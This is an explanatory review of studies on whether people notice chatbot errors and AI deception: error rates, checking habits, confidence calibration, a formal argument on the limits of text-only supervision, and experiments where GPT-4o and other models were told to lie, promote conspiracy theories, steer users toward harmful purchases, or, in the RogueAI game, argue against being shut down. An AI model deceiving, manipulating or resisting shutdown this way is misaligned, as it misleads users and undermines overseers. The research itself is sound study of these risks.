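Kubsch cites two measurements published in 2026. Physicians judged 5% to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. In research proposals that an advanced model wrote without drawing on the scientific literature, 44.5% of the references were fabricated.

Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for details such as the headline and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time. It used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

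These figures can't be combined into a general error rate, because an unsafe answer isn't necessarily false and the model that wrote the research proposals had to produce references without looking them up. Newer versions may also do better than the ChatGPT of March 2025. But the figures vary by kind of question, so experience with one kind can mislead. A patient who had found a chatbot's medical answers reliable might badly overestimate the accuracy of its references.

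Users also can't easily learn from personal experience how often a system is wrong. Suppose a user checks 20 answers on a topic and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 correct answers in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). If the user checked 1,000 answers and found no mistakes, the same reasoning would give an upper limit of 0.3%. Researchers can check that many answers from an AI system, which they could hardly do for a stranger. However, their results apply only to the version and the kind of question they tested.

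### What people say about checking

In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they check answers at least sometimes (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). They mainly checked by looking for information elsewhere or inspecting sources, and made less use of the AI system's own statements of confidence.

F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026) found that 29.9% of users regularly checked chatbot answers, 34.6% sometimes did, and 35.5% rarely or never did. Yet 89.5% thought checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. F-Secure sells security products and may benefit from showing that people are careless, so its figures call for some caution.

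Ulmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that users know chatbots make things up but examine answers closely only when the stakes are high. Kubsch cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers who trusted AI more thought less critically about its output. They might have been complacent, or they might have used AI for tasks it did reliably, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

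The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. This is partly because fewer people use chatbots for news. Among chatbot users who clicked through, 44% said they wanted to verify facts.

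### What people do

Records of actual use avoid the problem that people may exaggerate how careful they are. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 user replies to checkable AI answers from conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They used a language model to identify replies in which the user asked for support, asked for confirmation or disputed the answer.

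Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, during a week in January 2026. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and examined what they did after a search that produced an "AI Overview", Google's summary with links to its sources.

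| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Lin | Replies that questioned or disputed a checkable answer | 28.7% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which the user questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which the user checked facts | 8.7% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |

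The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Biswas and Lin left out replies that did not engage with a checkable claim and included any correction the user proposed. Neither they nor Anthropic could see whether a user looked something up outside the conversation, so both may have underestimated checking.

Chapekis and colleagues, who could see visits to other websites, found the lowest rate of checking. People clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with an Overview. But the researchers retrieved the search pages again in April, so some people may have seen a different summary or none, and the study did not count clicks on sources beyond the first three. Many searches are also too trivial to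 need checking.

A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found that users showed little interest in sources. ChatGPT users opened about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%, and engagement was no higher on any other system tested. Satisfaction remained high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

Checking varied widely around these averages. In a six-question experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted non-AI sources for every question and 63 for none. Biswas and Lin found that in the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because someone fixing a computer can often see at once that the advice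 has failed.

Users also seem to question Claude less when it produces something finished, such as a document or a program. They checked facts in 5.5% of those conversations and 9.2% of the others. Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem to need less scrutiny, but people may also have tested programs by running them.

### Whether a check can find a mistake

Someone who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" gets another answer from the same source. The reply may reveal a contradiction, but it is not independent evidence. Biswas and Lin counted such questions as checking, so even their 28.7% figure is a poor measure of how often users compared an answer with anything else.

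The answers often sound better supported than they are. In Biswas and Lin's sample, about 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Correcting for errors by the program that detected these appeals lowers the 32% to about 21%, and the records may lack some links that users saw. Still, a phrase such as "research suggests" is part of the unverified testimony, like the official in the quarantine texts.

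*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This fits the experiments on human lies, in which people did much better once they could compare a statement with something else.

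Checking less often can be reasonable because, as Kubsch points out, someone who checks everything loses the time that the AI was supposed to save. People mainly need to check the answers that are wrong, and for that they need some sign of which ones to doubt.

### Expressions of uncertainty

A careful human adviser signals uncertainty by saying "probably" or "I'm not sure". Ulmer and colleagues tested how well AI systems do this by giving six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary situations. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another it played a suspect under interrogation.

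They measured calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated source says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. Across their tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy reached 44 percentage points, and it varied greatly with the situation even though the questions were identical. Words such as "certainly" went with correct answers in some cases and wrong answers in others.

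Ulmer and colleagues conclude that epistemic vigilance works less well on AI systems. A person usually expresses confidence fairly consistently, so a listener can learn what a friend means by "probably", but a model may use the word differently from one conversation to the next. Users also can't examine the model's reasoning or intentions, and they often ask a question because they know too little to judge the answer.

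This argument is strongest when AI systems are compared with people one knows. A stranger's "possible" is also hard to interpret, since people use the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Someone who receives an anonymous text is no better able to examine the writer's intentions. The important difference from a stranger is that a person who talks to the same chatbot every day may come to feel they can read it.

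Asking a model to rate its confidence may not help users tell correct answers from fabrications. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four small, openly available models how confident they were in their answers. The models tended to report more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. When a randomly chosen correct answer was compared with a randomly chosen fabrication, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. Larger models may do better.

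People also disagree about what an AI system's stated confidence means. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. In a separate experiment with 5,151 people, labels showing confidence or sources slightly changed how people saw an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. People were sceptical about medical answers whatever the label.

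### Why text alone may not be enough

Mason and Anand also argue formally that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably verify its honesty. They call a model honest if it almost always gives the correct answer when there is one and almost always declines when there isn't. A model could fail this standard by guessing, without any attempt to deceive.

Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest model reports its conclusion. In another there is no such study, and an honest model declines to answer. Let ε be the share of failures that the standard allows. If the model's response depends only on the question, it will respond the same way in both worlds, so the chances of reporting the conclusion and of declining must fit within a single total of 1:

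(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ≤ 1

This is possible only if ε is at least 0.5, so no such model can be honest more than half the time in both worlds. The proof is correct but narrower than it may seem. A printed encyclopaedia with the same pages in both worlds would have the same problem, but a real model learns from text written in the actual world, which may show whether the study exists.

Mason and Anand therefore add a second argument, about a model that can look things up and a supervisor who rates its answers. It relies on four assumptions:

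1. The supervisor sees the question and the answer, but not the model's internal calculations or a reliable record of its sources.
2. Some plausible answer would be right in one world and a fabrication in the other.
3. Checking that answer would cost more than the supervisor can spend, in both worlds.
4. The supervisor's ratings depend only on what the supervisor sees.

The supervisor then sees the same thing in both worlds and has to give the same rating, so training on these ratings can't teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more supervisors doesn't help if each sees only what the previous one passes on.

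The third assumption fails when a user can check the claim elsewhere. A few minutes searching a database of scientific papers may show that the study does not exist, and the user can then tell the two worlds apart. The first assumption also fails if the system provides a trustworthy record of the documents it used. The other two still hold, because the fabrication is as plausible as before and the user still has to judge by what they can see. Mason and Anand acknowledge that people who prepare training data can also spend much longer on each answer, so the result mainly applies to quick checks of systems already in use.

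The third assumption remains realistic for claims about private events, or for long answers whose parts depend on each other. Ten claims can form up to 45 connected pairs, and a reader may have to check many of them. A successful check shows only that a claim is true. The claim may still have been a correct guess, much as Ibbieta's lie happened to be true.

The argument also allows that text sometimes contains useful clues. Mason and Anand gave their four models 200 questions, half of which had no answer and invited fabrication. Fabrications tended to be longer, and ranking answers by length alone marked a fabrication as more suspicious than a genuine answer about 63% of the time. No combination of textual clues did better than 70%. By the same measure, the average person judging human lies would score about 57%, given the mean d′ of 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found.

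Without any checking, 75.8% of the models' responses were acceptable. When the researchers checked the longest 30% of responses and replaced the fabrications they found with a refusal to answer, the acceptable share rose to 87.6%. Checking a random 30% would have raised it to about 83%, assuming every error found was corrected. So more than half of the improvement would have come without any skill in choosing which responses to check.

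## Experiments in which an AI system gives false or deceptive statements

Chatbot usage records show how often people question an answer, but not how often they believe a false one. In an experiment, researchers can measure this because they decide in advance which statements will be false. They usually do this by instructing a language model to mislead people or to give wrong answers. The researchers therefore intend the deception, whether or not a model can intend anything.

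### A game with one deceptive AI

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that visitors to an Italian science festival played over three days. The player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email from the festival's account, and then shuts down the one that seems guilty. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One has instructions to always tell the truth. The other's instructions say that it sent the email and that it is allowed, but not required, to lie. Players can ask each agent up to four questions and know that exactly one of the two may deceive them.

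Players picked the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. The 95% confidence interval is:

56.6% ± 1.96 × √(0.566 × 0.434 ÷ 415) = 56.6% ± 4.8 percentage points

The true rate for such players is therefore probably between 52% and 61%, slightly better than guessing. The calculation treats every game as independent, but some visitors may have played more than once.

This seems a little better than the 54% average for judging human speakers, but choosing between a deceptive agent and an honest one is easier than judging a single speaker. For a choice between two, signal detection theory gives:

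share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ is the inverse of z. The average d′ for human speakers, 0.24, gives 57%. So the players were about as good at this as people are at judging strangers, even though the players could ask their own questions.

Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Nor did any of the common strategies.

| What the player did | Share of games | Accuracy | Accuracy in other games |
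|---|---|---|---|
| Accused an agent directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asked about a specific fact of the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| Asked what the other agent would say | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

An accusation may backfire by prompting a convincing denial, or players may have made accusations when they had learned little from their other questions. The difference may also be due to chance, which alone would produce one at least that large about 6% of the time.

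Questions about facts probably failed because players had nothing to compare the answers with. People judge human suspects much better when they know the facts of the case, but these players knew only what was in a short case file, which both agents also had. The honest agent could also look evasive. In a scenario about stolen bank passwords, its instructions said that it had been switched off at the time, was embarrassed about this, and should mention it only if asked about that period. Players couldn't tell the agents apart by motive either, because both had instructions to persuade the player not to shut them down.

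### Signs that the players missed

The deceptive agent's answers did differ from the honest agent's. They averaged 71 words, compared with 75, and 30% of them included expressions such as "maybe" or "I don't remember", compared with 17%. The deceptive agent also asked the player three times as many questions. Candussio and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these differences, and it picked the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time in games they had left out of the fitting. Choosing the agent that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

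The researchers conclude that players missed a reliable signal. But the model, like programs that detect human lies, had learned from solved examples, in this case more than 300 games. Players typically had no such examples, and nobody could have known beforehand that short answers would be more suspicious. When Mason and Anand tested small language models, fabrications tended to be longer than correct answers, so a player who had learned to suspect long answers would have done worse than chance in this experiment.

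Some of the signal may also come from the instructions, which told the deceptive agent to "divert" if the player asked how it had sent the email. An agent following this instruction will tend to say little and ask questions back. A model told to invent a detailed alibi might do the opposite. So although the 75.6% is good evidence that this agent's behavior revealed its deception, it is weak evidence that the same is true of deceptive AI systems in general.

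The game was also fictional and used a single model, and the visitors' experience with chatbots is unknown. Its most unusual feature may be that visitors were told there was a 50% chance that the chatbot would deceive them. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice get such a warning.

### Explanations for false headlines

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested people without such a warning. They later published the experiment at the CHI computing conference in 2025. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia.

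After each rating, an AI system told the participant that the statement was true or that it was false, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants got only this feedback, and others also got a short explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong, but participants learned this only at the end. They had no other source to check during the experiment. The experiment measured what they believed, not whether they thought the system was deceiving them.

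Wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, but the researchers had not planned this comparison. Honest explanations also have less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three.

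Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, so the conclusion would not follow even if the explanation were true. For example, a mayor hasn't necessarily resigned just because many people have criticised her. People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, by 0.35 points, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. This fits the idea that hearers assess arguments as well as sources. But a liar can easily make an argument valid by inventing a suitable premise, and the hearer then needs to know that the premise is false.

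Participants who said they knew more about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. Participants rated their own knowledge rather than taking a test, so the result is consistent with the experiments in which people with relevant knowledge rejected false statements.

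The paper appears to have reversed the answers in one of its trivia examples. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The results for headlines do not depend on this item.

### Newer models that argue for false claims

Readers of GPT-3's short explanations could not get a reply to their doubts, but newer models can hold a conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and left it free to lie. They told participants about any deception only afterwards.

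In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Their belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the model argued for it, and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. With the standard version and 814 other people, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment, although a fact-checking program rated about nine in ten of the theories false. During the conversation, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

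Arguing for the truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

People showed little sign of noticing that the model was misleading them. About 27% of its main factual claims were false when it argued for a theory, compared with 12% when it argued against one. Yet participants rated it about equally unbiased either way and thought its arguments for the theories were stronger. They may have liked hearing that a theory they half believed was right. The researchers did not ask participants whether the model had lied, so this is only indirect evidence about whether people can detect deception.

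Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured choices instead of beliefs. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. As they answered, they chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them toward the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong one on the rest. The persuader was either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They were not allowed to search the web.

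| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 54.3% |
| Human | 85.1% | 64.6% |

If half of the persuasion attempts were honest and half deceptive, quiz takers would average 71.5% with Claude and 74.9% with a human. Claude was more persuasive, but quiz takers would score slightly lower with it because its deception lowered their scores more than its honest advice raised them.

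Quiz takers resisted Claude's wrong advice a little more than half the time, but they may not have detected any deception. Someone who already knows the answer to a trivia question can ignore bad advice without wondering about the adviser's motives. Quiz takers followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which did not happen with human persuaders.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

A chatbot that recommends a product might serve the seller instead of the user. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 233 people, who thought the research was about personalized AI advice. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, involving either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then rated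 them again.

One option was good and the other three were harmful. For instance, one tracker cost more than the buyer's budget, and another had a low price but a subscription that would eventually exceed it. Some participants had a neutral adviser. Others had an adviser with hidden instructions to steer them toward a particular harmful option, and some of these advisers also had a list of manipulative tactics.

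| Adviser | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Switched to a harmful option: personal problems | Mentioned signs of influence: purchases | Mentioned signs of influence: personal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.8% |

The adviser's hidden aim strongly affected people's choices, and the tactics added little to that effect. Even with a neutral adviser, people switched to a harmful option fairly often, sometimes from another harmful one.

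The last two columns come from open-ended comments about the adviser. Nobody asked participants directly whether it had an ulterior motive, so more of them may have suspected one than mentioned it. Each group had only about 40 people, but at least three quarters of every group called the adviser helpful.

Participants couldn't look up the trackers, which did not exist, but they could see the options' descriptions and the buyer's budget, so they could have noticed that the recommended tracker did not fit the budget. The advisers with a list of tactics often drew attention away from such drawbacks or presented them as benefits, for example by calling a high price an investment in oneself. A person who has the relevant facts may therefore still need to compare them with the advice. People spending their own money might have taken more care to do so.

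### Wrong answers from an ordinary assistant

People also follow bad advice when the adviser isn't trying to persuade them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

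Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which gave a short reason for each answer. They did not know that its instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the AI assistant solved 46% of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71% of the problems on which it was right and 32% of those on which it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

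These participants could have checked the answers without any outside source. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. However, people may have consulted the assistant mainly on problems they found difficult, so they might follow fewer than 80% of wrong answers to questions they understand better. In a second experiment, people followed wrong answers about as often with a 30-second limit (72%) as without one (75%).

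People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Shaw also blames the assistant's manner, describing AI in an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026) as a source that "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt". If so, users can't count on hesitation to reveal a wrong answer, as it might have in the detective game.

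### Rejecting accurate verdicts

Too little trust can also make people less accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people rated the truthfulness of statements about events such as car accidents and surgery. They saw each statement next to a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers set its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told participants which figure applied.

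They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

| Stated accuracy of the detector | AUC of the detector alone | AUC of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The accurate detector probably helped people a great deal, since those with the weak one did about as well as people normally do without any aid. But people with the accurate detector would have done even better by copying its verdicts. They disagreed with it mainly about statements it labeled as lies. On a 100-point scale, they rated those statements 17 points more truthful than it did, but rated statements it labeled as true only 3 points less truthful. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume honesty and hesitate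 to call someone a liar.

People's judgments also differed more from the detector's confident accusations than from its hesitant ones. Someone who ignored the detector and always chose the middle of the scale would show the same pattern, because the middle is further from a confident verdict than from a hesitant one.

Some distrust was reasonable, because participants couldn't check the 89% accuracy the researchers claimed and never learned whether a verdict was right. Real programs for detecting lies average about 74% accuracy. But in a 2021 experiment that Loconte and colleagues cite, a real program was 69% accurate by itself, and accuracy fell to about chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

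People accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles but resisted a lie detector that was usually right. Perhaps they think computers are good at puzzles but that they themselves understand people better. Consistent with this, participants who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts.

### Warnings, motives and evidence

A useful safeguard should make people reject more false statements without making them reject more true ones. The detective game suggests that a warning alone does not do this. Its players were clearly warned that one of two agents might lie, but they still did little better than chance because the warning did not identify which one. The experiment had no group without a warning, though, so it can't show how much effect the warning had.

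Disclosing a motive could help more if it showed people which statements to doubt. If Sabour's participants had known which tracker the adviser was promoting, they could have discounted its praise for that tracker and still used the rest of its advice. Even this might not be enough, since people in the coin-jar experiment still discounted the advice too little.

Information about a detector's accuracy had a similar partial effect in Loconte's experiment. People's judgments differed from the accurate detector's accusations by an average of 17 points, compared with 22 points for the weak detector's. This adjustment was in the right direction but too small for people to match the accurate detector.

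The clearest improvement appeared in a third experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people. Half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right.

| When people consulted the assistant | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct answer | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |

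People rejected fewer of the correct answers, which wouldn't have happened if they had only become more suspicious. If each rejection is counted as a judgment that the answer was wrong, d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. People also did much better on a problem without the assistant (64%, up from 42%), so they probably put more effort into working out the answers.

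Effort helps with a puzzle because the person can solve it, but even with payment and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong answers they received. Effort would not help much with a claim that people can't work out for themselves, such as that a friend of somebody's aunt had met the president.

After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, then had it rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. This shows that the damage was reversible, but not that participants had become better judges. They could check the rebuttal no better than the original argument, and the researchers did not test whether a false rebuttal of a true claim would have worked as well.

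In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it took. When it argued for conspiracy theories, 6% of its main factual claims were false, down from 23%, and these conversations raised belief by only 4.6 points. Arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11 points. In a fourth experiment, a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

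These measures protected people without requiring them to detect anything. But the operator of a chatbot chooses its model and instructions, so an operator who wants to deceive users can leave out the instruction to be accurate. Users usually can't see the instructions, so they can't tell whether a chatbot has been given that one.
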